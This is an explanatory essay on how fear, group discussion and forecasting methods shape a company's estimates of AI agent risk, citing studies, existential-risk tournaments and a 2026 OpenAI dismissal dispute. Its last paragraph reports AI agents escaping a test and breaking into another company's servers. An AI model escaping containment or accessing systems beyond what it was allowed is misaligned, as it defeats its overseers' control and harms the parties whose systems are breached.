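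Kok and colleagues repeated their case against fear appeals in a 2018 article. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* lists seven published comments on that article. Opponents of fear appeals argue that they provoke defensive reactions and work only in rare cases, while supporters argue that they improve attitudes, intentions and behaviour. White and Albarracín, for instance, replied that fear appeals do change behaviour in laboratory experiments. In more recent pooled results, telling people that they were capable of the protective action made no difference to how well a fear appeal worked, which complicates the advice to add efficacy. Telling the eight employees that they are capable of acting may therefore achieve little.

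On some subjects, there is also little evidence about behaviour outside the laboratory. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, 42 of them published between 2020 and 2024. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one study measured behaviour. In that study, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal, and vaccination rates did not differ. An AI company could similarly mistake intentions for behaviour if it counted the safeguards employees wanted at the end of a frightening session but never checked which ones they installed.

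### Fear, anger and the estimated risk

Health researchers can treat compliance as success because they already know that the advice is good. A tetanus vaccine protects someone who greatly overestimates the danger just as well as someone who judges it correctly. An AI company doesn't yet know which precautions are worth taking, and it needs an accurate estimate of the risk to find out.

Suppose the true risk is 4%, but a frightening session raises the group's estimate to 9%, and the company pays for a person to approve each of the agent's actions. The session worked by the standards of fear-appeal research, because people acted on it. But, as in the earlier example, the approvals cost more than the expected loss they prevent. The company may also use the 9% estimate when assigning its security team, and so take people away from a more dangerous project.

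There is good evidence that fear can raise estimates in this way. Lerner and Keltner (2001) proposed that two unpleasant emotions can have opposite effects on judgments of risk, and in their studies fearful people were more pessimistic about the future and angry people more optimistic. *Portrait of The Angry Decision Maker* (Lerner and Tiedens, 2006) explains the difference by what each emotion leads people to assume. Angry people feel sure about what happened, blame somebody for it and believe they can still influence the situation, while fearful people feel uncertain and less in control. Both emotions carry over to later judgments, even about unrelated things.

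The largest experiment on this took place two months after the 11 September 2001 terrorist attacks, with 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) describes how the researchers randomly assigned each person to write about what made them most angry, afraid or sad about the attacks, in enough detail that a reader might feel the same. Each person then saw a picture and heard an audio clip chosen to strengthen that emotion. The anger group's material was about people in an Arab country celebrating the attacks, the fear group's was about the threat of anthrax and bioterrorism, and the sadness group's was about a pregnant widow.

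Everyone then estimated the chances of eight events in the next 12 months, both for themselves and for the average American. Five concerned terrorism, such as being hurt in an attack, and three were routine risks, such as catching the flu. Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003) report in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* that fear raised the estimates and anger lowered them. People who were already more afraid also gave higher estimates, and people who were already angrier gave lower ones. Men gave lower estimates than women, and differences in emotion accounted for 60 to 80% of that gap.

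The fear group heard about anthrax, and one question was about the chance of taking antibiotics for anthrax, so the clip may have raised that estimate by bringing the subject to mind rather than by causing fear. This explanation works less well for the routine risks, because *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (Carpenter, 2003) reports that frightened people were also more pessimistic about dying from causes unrelated to terrorism. Since no group was in a neutral mood, the experiment shows more clearly that fear and anger lead to different estimates than how much each emotion changes them.

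*More Afraid Than We Should Be* (Vedantam, 2003) reports that people put their own chance of being directly affected by a terrorist attack within a year at 20%, and the average American's at 48%. Both estimates were far too high, since even 20% of a country of about 285 million people would mean 57 million victims. The estimates also contradict each other, because the sample represented the whole country, and the average person's risk cannot be both 20% and 48%. Employees of an AI company might make the same mistake by giving their own agent a 4% chance of causing harm and similar agents at other companies 10%.

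Since everyone's estimates were too high, anger made them more accurate and fear made them less so. This isn't a reason to make a risk team angry, because anger would have made the estimates worse if they had started too low. Lerner and Tiedens also describe angry people as careless in their thinking and eager to act.

A recent replication supports only part of the theory. In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) repeated the first three of Lerner and Keltner's studies with 780 Americans recruited online. More fearful people were again less optimistic overall, and angrier people were more optimistic once the researchers controlled for fear and happiness. But for bad events, the kind that matter here, both fear and anger were associated with pessimism. Optimism about avoiding such events correlated at −0.36 with fear and −0.28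 with anger.

Those three studies measured how fearful or angry people generally are, without trying to change how they felt. A fearful person might be pessimistic because they live in a dangerous neighbourhood or have poor health, and their pessimism might be accurate. Lu and colleagues left out Lerner and Keltner's fourth study, which did induce the emotions, so Lu and colleagues' results don't contradict the terrorism experiment. For a catastrophe exercise, the claim that fear raises risk estimates looks fairly secure, but the claim that anger lowers them looks less secure.

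If anger does lower risk estimates, the choice of scenario could affect the employees' judgments. They could be angry at a thief who tricks the agent into handing over customers' data, but they would have nobody to blame, and would be left uncertain, if the agent did something nobody could explain. The group might then give the second scenario a higher probability even if the risks were equal. No experiment described here tested this, and ordinary Americans judging terrorism two months after an attack were probably more emotional than engineers discussing their own product. But both groups had to judge a rare, frightening event with very little relevant data.

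### A talk about human extinction

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) studied a message about a much larger AI catastrophe. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human data. The audience asked questions afterward.

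Before and after the event, audience members chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent. They were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside intervention. About 180 people attended, and 89 could be matched across both surveys. Their average estimate, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher range, six to a lower one, and 54 chose the same range both times.

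People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more. Nine of the 15 who said they had heard or read a little about it raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. People with different levels of knowledge had started with similar estimates, but afterwards the less knowledgeable tended to give higher ones. If an AI company invited its whole staff to a talk like this, the sales team might come away more worried than the engineers, although neither group would have learned anything about the company's own agent.

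Average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people whose estimates increased tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares take this as further evidence that people changed their beliefs. That may be right, but it doesn't mean the new beliefs were more accurate. In Heath and Gonzalez's experiments, discussion made people more confident in their sports predictions without improving the predictions.

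The event had no comparison group, and Kestin and Soares were evaluating their own presentation. They acknowledge that some people may have felt pressure to report a higher risk after hearing a speaker argue for one, even though the survey was anonymous. The surveys also didn't measure how frightened people were, so the increase could have come from the arguments, fear or a wish to agree with the speaker. It is also unclear whether 56.9% was more accurate than 50.5%. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5% to a similar question, which did not include the assumption about outside intervention. If they were roughly right, the talk made its audience's estimates less accurate.

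An AI company could run a more informative experiment by randomly dividing its staff into three groups and giving each the same facts about a possible failure. The first group would get a plain list, the second a vivid story, and the third a vivid story followed by a practical safeguard. Everyone would then forecast minor incidents and the results of upcoming tests, so the company could score the forecasts within weeks. It could also record which groups later installed safeguards. The vivid story might produce the most action and the worst forecasts, which the company could not learn from a survey of attitudes.

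### People who prepare by expecting the worst

Some people seem to benefit from thinking about disaster. A student with good grades may insist that an exam will go terribly, go over everything that could go wrong, and study for those problems. Psychologists call this strategy defensive pessimism, and the student's low expectations are a way to control anxiety.

*Defensive pessimism* (Norem and Cantor, 1986) tested the strategy in two experiments. Earlier research had found that anxiety and low expectations could both make people perform worse. The first experiment found that defensive pessimists could use low expectations to stop anxiety from becoming debilitating. In the second, an experimenter interfered with the strategy by telling some students that they would probably do well, given their good record. Defensive pessimists who were told this did worse than those who were not.

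Spencer and Norem (1996) randomly assigned defensive pessimists and optimists to one of three exercises just before a game of darts: imagining mistakes and how to correct them, imagining a perfect performance, or relaxing. The defensive pessimists threw best after imagining mistakes. The optimists threw best after relaxing, and did worse even when they had imagined a perfect performance. A compulsory worst-case session could therefore help some employees and hinder others, and the team's average might show no effect.

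Planning may be the useful part of defensive pessimism. Early questionnaires identified defensive pessimists partly by asking whether they thought about doing badly, which mixes expecting failure with thinking ahead. *If you plan, then you can* separates the two. In two studies, people more inclined to reflect and plan put more effort into their goals, considered them more important and began with higher expectations. Pessimism made people more anxious, lowered their expectations and hindered their performance. An employee may therefore get most of the benefit by working out what to do if the agent starts deleting records, without first becoming convinced that it will.

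Defensive pessimism differs from both depression and general pessimism. Defensive pessimists use their worries to work harder, while people with depression often lose interest and energy, and general pessimists can expect most things to go badly without preparing for them. A high risk estimate isn't a sign of any of these. The colleague who put the agent's risk at 20% may have looked at comparable launches and found that no one had tested the backups. The way to respond is to examine those reasons, and calling the colleague a pessimist avoids doing so.

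A defensive pessimist's predictions need some caution. A student with good grades who predicts failure is using the prediction to prepare, so it is a poor forecast of the exam result. An employee who does the same might estimate a risk at 20% when the evidence supports 5%, and work better as a result. The group should welcome this employee's list of possible failures but ask for the evidence behind the estimate.

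The experiments on defensive pessimism provide very little evidence on whether rehearsing failure makes risk estimates more accurate. They measured how well individuals performed short tasks, and a nervous dart player can affect the next throw by concentrating. A reviewer can't similarly improve an estimate of the chance of a rare disaster by being calm and well prepared. The results are more relevant to staff who will have to shut down a malfunctioning agent under pressure, although these staff would work as a team and might wait years for the emergency.

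### Choices for the facilitator

Before showing anyone vivid material, the facilitator can ask employees to write down a private estimate, read a plain list of the possible failures with the safeguards and the base rate beside them, and estimate again. The facilitator then tells the story of the hospital, which contains the same facts, and collects a final estimate. If the estimates rise after the list, the employees can point to the entries that changed their minds. If they rise only after the story, fear or the story's vividness is a more likely cause.

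The first estimate has to be in writing because people may not remember it correctly. A frightened employee could sincerely remember having said 9% all along. Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2005), in *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks*, questioned Americans again a year after the first terrorism survey. Many people's estimates had changed, but they remembered their old estimates as closer to their new ones than they had been. Fear and anger again pushed estimates in opposite directions, including estimates of past risks.

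A break between the story and the final estimate may help people calm down, but it may not undo the story's effect on their judgment. Lerner and Tiedens argue that an emotion continues to influence judgments until people have resolved the problem that caused it. Explaining an event can also make it seem more likely for at least a week. A more reliable precaution is to have colleagues who saw only the plain list make the final estimate. The people who heard the story can then work on safeguards, and a little fear may help them do that.

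The facilitator can also add an unrelated question to both rounds, such as the chance that flu will keep more than a tenth of the staff at home in the same week. A story about an AI agent contains no information about flu, so if the average answer rises from 10% to 15% after the story, the session has probably made people more pessimistic in general. The company should then be suspicious of the rise in its estimates for the agent too. With only eight employees, such a change could easily be due to chance, so the company would learn more by asking the question at every session and combining the results.

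Each frightening scenario should come with a response that participants can carry out. The response should be specific, such as requiring a person to approve every deletion starting on Monday, because a goal like "improve AI safety" gives them nothing to do. It helps if the facilitator names the engineer who will make the change. As after a premortem, the team should estimate the risk both with and without the response.

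The response also has to work. Efficacy in Witte's model is a belief, so a facilitator could calm employees by saying that the company can restore any deleted record from a backup, even if nobody has tested the backups. That would make them feel safer without reducing the risk. It would be better to show them a recent test result, or to make running a test the first task. Where no good safeguard exists, the facilitator should say so and ask whether the company should postpone the launch or withhold the permission. Management has to be willing to do either, or the employees will be in the position that the model associates with denial.

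The facilitator can give participants some choice about how they prepare. Those who like to rehearse failures could spend 20 minutes alone writing down what might go wrong and how they would respond, while others work through a checklist of the AI agent's permissions. Both groups would still have to cover the same dangers. An hour before launch, short instructions for stopping the agent would probably help the engineer running it more than another disaster scenario, unless the engineer asks for one.

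## Discussing risks in a group without suppressing dissent

Suppose that before they talk, the eight employees privately put the chance of serious harm at 2%, 3%, 3%, 4%, 4%, 5%, 9% and 20%. The median is 4%. The colleague who wrote 20% is the only one who knows that nobody has tested the backups. In the discussion, this colleague might explain the problem and persuade the others to raise their estimates. Or the colleague might hear several people say 3% or 4%, assume they know something reassuring about the backups, and say 5%.

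### Groupthink and its critics

Groupthink is the psychologist Irving Janis's term for what happens when a cohesive group puts agreement ahead of examining alternatives. He developed the idea in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) from American foreign-policy failures such as the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, and revised it in 1982.

In Janis's model, the main condition for groupthink is cohesion, meaning that members value belonging to the group. Cohesion becomes dangerous when the group is cut off from outsiders, its members think alike, its leader pushes a favourite plan, or it has no set method for weighing options. Stress adds to the danger, especially when members see little hope of finding anything better than the leader's plan.

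Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable and sure of their own morality. They explain away warnings and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They censor their own doubts, take silence for agreement and put pressure on anyone who objects, and some of them take it upon themselves to keep unwelcome information from the group. At the AI company, an engineer would be doing this last thing if they told the colleague with the 20% estimate not to bother the manager with the backups before launch. A group with these symptoms considers few options, neglects the risks of the one it prefers and makes no plan in case that option fails.

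Janis's groupthink model fits the cases he chose, but this is weak support because he already knew how they had ended. A historian who looks for suppressed doubts before a disaster will usually find some, and might find just as many before a success. In *Assessing Political Group Dynamics*, Tetlock and colleagues (1992) had raters apply a standard set of descriptions to historians' accounts of ten decisions. Faults in organisation and procedure predicted the symptoms of groupthink, but cohesion and outside threats did not.

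Esser (1998) reviewed the case studies and laboratory experiments on groupthink in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*. There were few experiments, and they gave little support to Janis's claim about cohesion. The evidence about leaders was stronger. In a 1977 experiment by Flowers, groups whose leaders encouraged discussion proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts than groups whose leaders pushed their own solution, whether or not the members knew each other well. Esser still thought the theory valuable, mainly for the research it had inspired.

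Later critics questioned other parts of Janis's groupthink model. Kramer (1998) drew on records released after Janis wrote, and argued that political calculation explained the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions better than a wish for agreement did. Baron (2005), in *So Right It's Wrong*, argued that many of the symptoms appear in ordinary groups without Janis's special conditions. If so, a company can't assume it is safe from groupthink just because its staff are relaxed or hardly know each other. Eight people agreeing on 4% isn't proof of groupthink either, since they may all have seen the same good evidence.

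Making a team less friendly would probably achieve nothing, but there is reasonable evidence for having the manager speak last. In Klein's premortem the project manager goes first, which may help when the task is to admit weaknesses. But a manager who opens with "I'd say 3%" gives everyone a number to agree with. The manager could therefore go first when the group lists possible failures and last when it estimates probabilities.

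### Polarization and unshared facts

Discussion can also distort a group's judgment when nobody is holding back, by moving the group further in the direction it already leaned. This effect is called group polarization. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) had small groups of Colorado citizens discuss three political questions, including whether the United States should sign a treaty on global warming. Groups from liberal Boulder became more favourable to the treaty, while those from conservative Colorado Springs became more opposed. Members of each group also agreed more with one another after the discussion, even when they gave their opinions privately.

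One explanation is that members of a group that leans one way mostly hear arguments for that side, including some that are new to them. Another is that people like to hold the group's favoured view at least as strongly as others do. Both explanations apply whether the group leans towards alarm or reassurance. If an AI company fills a workshop with people who already want to delay a launch, each may leave with several more reasons for delay. A meeting of the product team could likewise give its members more reasons to launch. The Colorado groups discussed policies rather than probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show how far either meeting would move an estimate of 4%.

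Groups also tend to discuss what everyone knows and overlook facts that only one member knows. Suppose all eight employees know the same three reassuring facts about the agent, and each also knows one worrying fact that nobody else does. Each person sees three reasons to launch and one to wait. Together they have three reasons to launch and eight to wait, but they will discover this only if they share the facts that they alone know.

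In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) tested whether groups pool information that only some members have. Groups of four students chose among three imaginary candidates for student president, one of whom was better on the full evidence. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. At most about a quarter did when the researchers divided the information so that each member saw mostly that candidate's weaknesses, even though the members of each group together still had all the information.

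Chance is part of the reason. If each person who knows a fact has a probability p of mentioning it, and n people know it, the probability that it comes up is:

P(mentioned) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each employee has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact that all eight know has a 94% chance of coming up, while the fact that the backups are untested, which only one of them knows, has a 30% chance. The group can miss it even if nobody is afraid of the manager. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) found in a meta-analysis of 65 studies that groups whose members each had only part of the information were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members had all of it.

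Most of these experiments used strangers and puzzles with a known solution. Colleagues who know each other's jobs have an advantage because they know to ask the database engineer about the backups. But they may also assume that the engineer would have mentioned any problem. The leader could avoid relying on this assumption by asking each person to name one relevant fact that nobody else in the room is likely to know.

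### Private estimates and anonymous rounds

Collecting estimates privately keeps members of a group from copying each other. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about geography and crime, and let some of them see others' answers before revising their own. Those students' answers became more alike and their confidence grew, but their average answer did not become more accurate.

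The loss from copying can be large. If n people's estimates have the same standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the group's average is:

σ × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n]

Suppose each employee's estimate typically misses by 4 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the average of the eight estimates misses by about 1.4 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average misses by 3 points, which is less accurate than the average of two independent estimates. Writing estimates privately prevents employees from copying each other in the meeting, but it can't remove errors they share from reading the same optimistic test report.

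The Delphi method also lets participants exchange reasons anonymously. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed it in the 1950s. Participants first answer alone. A coordinator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and participants may revise their answers. The coordinator repeats this until the answers settle or further rounds seem pointless.

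In one of the first trials, which also concerned a catastrophe, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) asked seven experts to imagine that they were Soviet planners and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to reduce American munitions production by a set amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and their last from 167 to 360. Nobody found out whether the true number was near the final range, so the trial shows only that estimates can also converge when people answer anonymously.

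Later studies used questions with known answers. In a 1999 review, Rowe and Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple combination of independent answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in another two. Compared with groups that met and talked normally, Delphi groups were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and about equal in two. Many of the participants were students answering general-knowledge questions, but the method is meant for experts with different knowledge. It might do better with such experts, or worse if none of them knows much about the event.

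In the group of eight employees, anonymity would let the colleague who estimated 20% write "nobody has tested the backups" without publicly challenging the manager. The coordinator should share that reason along with the number. If the others see only that one person said 20%, they have no reason to move towards it, and the colleague may feel pressure to lower the estimate to 5%.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

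A company can also assign someone to disagree. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, compared three ways for groups to work on a business case. Some groups sought consensus. Others used a devil's advocate, with part of the group attacking the other part's recommendations. The rest used dialectical inquiry, in which two halves of the group developed opposing recommendations and then debated them.

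Raters judged the recommendations from both kinds of planned conflict to be better than those from consensus, and dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. However, members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to work together again. This is another reason not to judge a session by a satisfaction survey. It is also a drawback of planned conflict, because the eight employees will have to run the agent together after the meeting.

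*Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared assigned dissent with sincere dissent. People who faced a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than people who faced a devil's advocate, even when the devil's advocate was known to believe the position. In related work, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could prompt people to think of more arguments for their original view. People who know that an objection is part of a role may concentrate on answering it.

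The two sets of results are compatible because Schweiger and colleagues had no sincere dissenters in their comparison. The leader should first check the private estimates for real disagreement and ask the people with the lowest and highest estimates for their reasons. With estimates from 2% to 20%, nobody needs to be assigned to disagree. If all eight had written 4%, assigning somebody to argue for 20% would probably be better than nothing, as long as the group didn't mistake that argument for sincere dissent.

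A less obvious way to get people to share facts is to have them read a story before the discussion in which things could easily have turned out differently. Galinsky and Kray (2004) tested this in *From Thinking About What Might Have Been to Sharing What We Know*, using groups that worked on a murder mystery with the clues divided among their members. Groups that had read such a story discussed more of the clues that only one person held, and were more likely to identify the right suspect, than groups that had not.

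The technique's advantage over a premortem is that its story has nothing to do with the agent, so it shouldn't make harm from the agent seem more likely. But the experiments were small, and researchers have failed to reproduce many other effects of brief, unrelated tasks on later behaviour. Giving everyone a turn to contribute a fact takes as little effort and doesn't depend on changing anyone's mental state.

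### Results from forecasting teams

If discussion were mostly harmful, people who forecast in teams should do worse than people who work alone. In their tournament, Mellers and colleagues found the opposite. Besides the courses in probability and scenarios, they randomly assigned people to different levels of contact in the first year. Some worked alone, some worked alone but could see the distribution of other people's forecasts, and some joined online teams of up to 25. The second year dropped the middle option and limited ordinary teams to 15. These are the average Brier scores (lower is better) for questions open for at least a month:

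| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, alone but shown others' forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Year 1, teams | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Year 2, alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2, teams | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Year 2, superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

All the rows except the last are for people who had no training in probability or scenarios that year. The superforecasters were the 60 best performers from the first year, whom the organisers placed in five teams of 12. In both years, teams were better than lone forecasters at telling likely events from unlikely ones, and in the second year they were also better calibrated.

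These teams had some protection against bad discussions. Mellers and colleagues taught them to demand good evidence, explain their forecasts and criticise each other constructively. Members also worked online, recorded individual forecasts and saw scores on a public leaderboard. An hour-long meeting with the head of product has few of these protections. Team members who wrote more comments tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was only about 0.2, and keen forecasters may both comment more and forecast better.

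Most of the teams' advantage in the first year also came late in the period a question was open, when members could share news articles. In a question's first week, the advantage was only 0.02. The eight employees' situation is always like that first week, because they have to decide before the agent has done anything. The second year's results are more encouraging, with a first-week advantage of 0.08.

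Another difficulty is that the scores are averages for individuals. A team member with access to 14 colleagues' research should beat a person working alone. But an AI company can also take the median of eight independent estimates, and the table doesn't compare teams with that median.

Researchers also disagree about whether teams improved forecasting ability. In *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Mellers describes a reanalysis by Hauenstein and colleagues (2024). Participants could choose which questions to answer and when, so they could improve their scores by picking easy questions and waiting for more information. Hauenstein and colleagues built a model to separate these tactics from ability and concluded that teams and training had reduced ability.

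Mellers replies that choosing questions and timing are among the skills of a good forecaster. The original study also scored people relative to others on the same question, and teams kept their advantage after accounting for when people first forecast and how often they updated. But the eight employees must all answer the same question on the same afternoon, so skill at choosing questions won't help them. Mellers has proposed an experiment with Hauenstein's group in which everyone forecasts the same events during the same period. Its results would be more relevant to the company than either analysis of the old data.

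### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest test of whether discussion resolves disagreements about AI disasters was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The organizers asked applicants about their views on existential risk before they could join, according to the call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*.

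*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes an exercise in which participants first forecast alone on 59 questions. They then joined online groups made up of either superforecasters or experts. The organisers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second round of debate. Participants gave individual forecasts throughout, so nobody had to accept a group answer.

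Forecasts about the year 2100 can't be checked soon enough to reward accuracy, so organisers paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and also predicted other participants' forecasts well. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* uses the term "reciprocal scoring" for rewarding these predictions. This method lets dissenters keep an unusual view, since a person can put a risk at 20% and still be rewarded for correctly predicting that others will say 4%. But it rewards knowledge of what other people think, which is only a proxy for knowledge of the risk.

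The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the medians for catastrophe and extinction from all causes. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity. The last row compares superforecasters with the experts on AI:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
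| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. Disagreement about how soon powerful AI would arrive explains only part of the gap on AI. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, assuming that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. The median was 1% for superforecasters and 6% for the AI experts who replied.

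Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share good arguments. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and felt freer to do so when nobody could soon prove them wrong. The forecasts support this explanation, since people who were strongly worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These people also overestimated how worried other participants were about the long term.

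The two camps seem to have heard each other's views and kept their own, a problem closer to the opposite of groupthink or polarization. Neither side was necessarily unreasonable, because someone who has already heard the best arguments has no reason to change their mind after hearing them again. But at most one of the two median estimates of AI extinction risk can be right, so a debate that worked perfectly should have changed someone's estimate.

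Participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format. Discussion took place in written threads among a dozen or so mostly anonymous usernames, and one participant remembered often waiting more than a week for a reply. Another wanted video calls to find the source of disagreements. There were 59 questions, too many for anyone to discuss them all thoroughly. According to figures that readers took from the full report, 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out, so many people who might have changed their minds, or someone else's, had left. An AI company could put the colleagues who estimated 2% and 20% in a room together for an hour with one question, but the tournament provides little evidence about what would happen.

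The way a question is asked can also create disagreement. In a related survey, members of the public gave a median of 5% for the risk of extinction when asked for a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when asked for odds and shown examples of rare events. Forecasters used to small probabilities would probably be less affected, but a company should still ask everyone the question in the same way.

Some of the short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of 172 questions, a total that apparently counts the parts of the original 59 separately. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters had done so more:

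| AI result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

This should make people more cautious about the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, to the extent that those estimates assumed slow progress. But all four results reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones. Forecasters also overestimated progress in some green technologies, experts more so than superforecasters. Across all resolved questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering in their own fields.

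Forecasting Research Institute analysts found no significant correlation between the accuracy of people's short-term forecasts and their views on long-term risk. So an AI company can't settle an argument between an employee who puts the risk at 2% and one who puts it at 20% by checking who better predicted last year's test scores. Progress on a test and harm from an agent may depend on different things.

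The scoring did support using the median of a group's forecasts, which was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual forecast. Individuals failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the existing trend. The medians showed weak signs of beating the first rule but not the second. Many questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends, which such rules tend to forecast well. The employees could add the forecast from a rule like this to their list as a ninth estimate, since the manager's opinion can't influence it.

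### Looking for facts that would change both sides' minds

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a smaller, more focused debate that the Forecasting Research Institute held after the tournament. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for two months in 2023. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

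The organisers asked both sides to look for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. This is called an adversarial collaboration, because opponents agree in advance on what would count as evidence. Neither side changed its estimates much during the project. The answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

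The sceptics and the worried group agreed more about the distant future, giving a 30% and a 40% chance respectively that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. So some of their original disagreement was about how soon things would go badly wrong and which outcomes counted. A group that argues only about its final percentages could miss this.

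Employees who disagree about an agent should have an easier task, since they can test backups this week. Suppose the colleague at 20% thinks the test is equally likely to succeed or fail, and would move to 8% after a success and 32% after a failure. The colleague at 2% thinks success is 90% likely, and would move to 1% after a success and 11% after a failure. The gap between them, now 18 points, would shrink to 7 if the backups worked and grow to 21 if they didn't.

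A failed test would leave the two colleagues' estimates further apart in percentage points, but both would be much more worried. The test is worth doing even if their estimates still differ, because it could change the decision. At an approval threshold of 5%, only one colleague wants the approvals now, but both would want them after a failure.

### Selection and money at AI companies

The experiments mostly used volunteers who could disagree without consequences. Employees of an AI company work in the same field for the same employer, and often share a view of what AI will become. Any of these could affect what they say, but it isn't always obvious in which direction.

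Companies may attract people who already think alike. In the tournament, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members prioritise catastrophic risks. This could mean that people who understand the risks join the movement, that the movement makes people more worried, or that the organisers recruited the experts through its networks. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned. Their unfamiliarity might explain their lack of concern, but people who aren't worried also have less reason to read about safety.

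A workshop of only safety staff could therefore start with too high an estimate, and one of only product engineers with too low an estimate. Mixing the two groups is sensible. The tournament suggests that they may keep their original estimates even after discussion, but the company would at least learn that they disagree.

Employees may also have money at stake. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, OpenAI at a valuation that could exceed $1 trillion and Anthropic at one that could approach $2 trillion. An employee with shares has a reason to avoid delaying a profitable launch, but also a reason to prevent a disaster that would make the shares worthless. The reason to avoid delay is probably stronger when the risk is small or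 distant. None of the evidence described here measures how owning shares affects employees' risk estimates.

### Secrecy, rank and the OpenAI dismissals

Secrecy makes it harder to bring in a sincere dissenter from outside, because outsiders can't see the evidence. It can also keep evidence from people inside the company. If only the security team may read a report on how the agent failed a test, the other employees will estimate the risk without that evidence. The company could give the whole group a summary of the failure that leaves out the details an attacker would need.

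A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether secrecy rules are also suppressing dissent. On 9 October 2026, the company said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

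The researchers disagreed. Korbak said the reason given had been the manner of communicating with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, but that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. The researchers wrote to OpenAI's oversight groups that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

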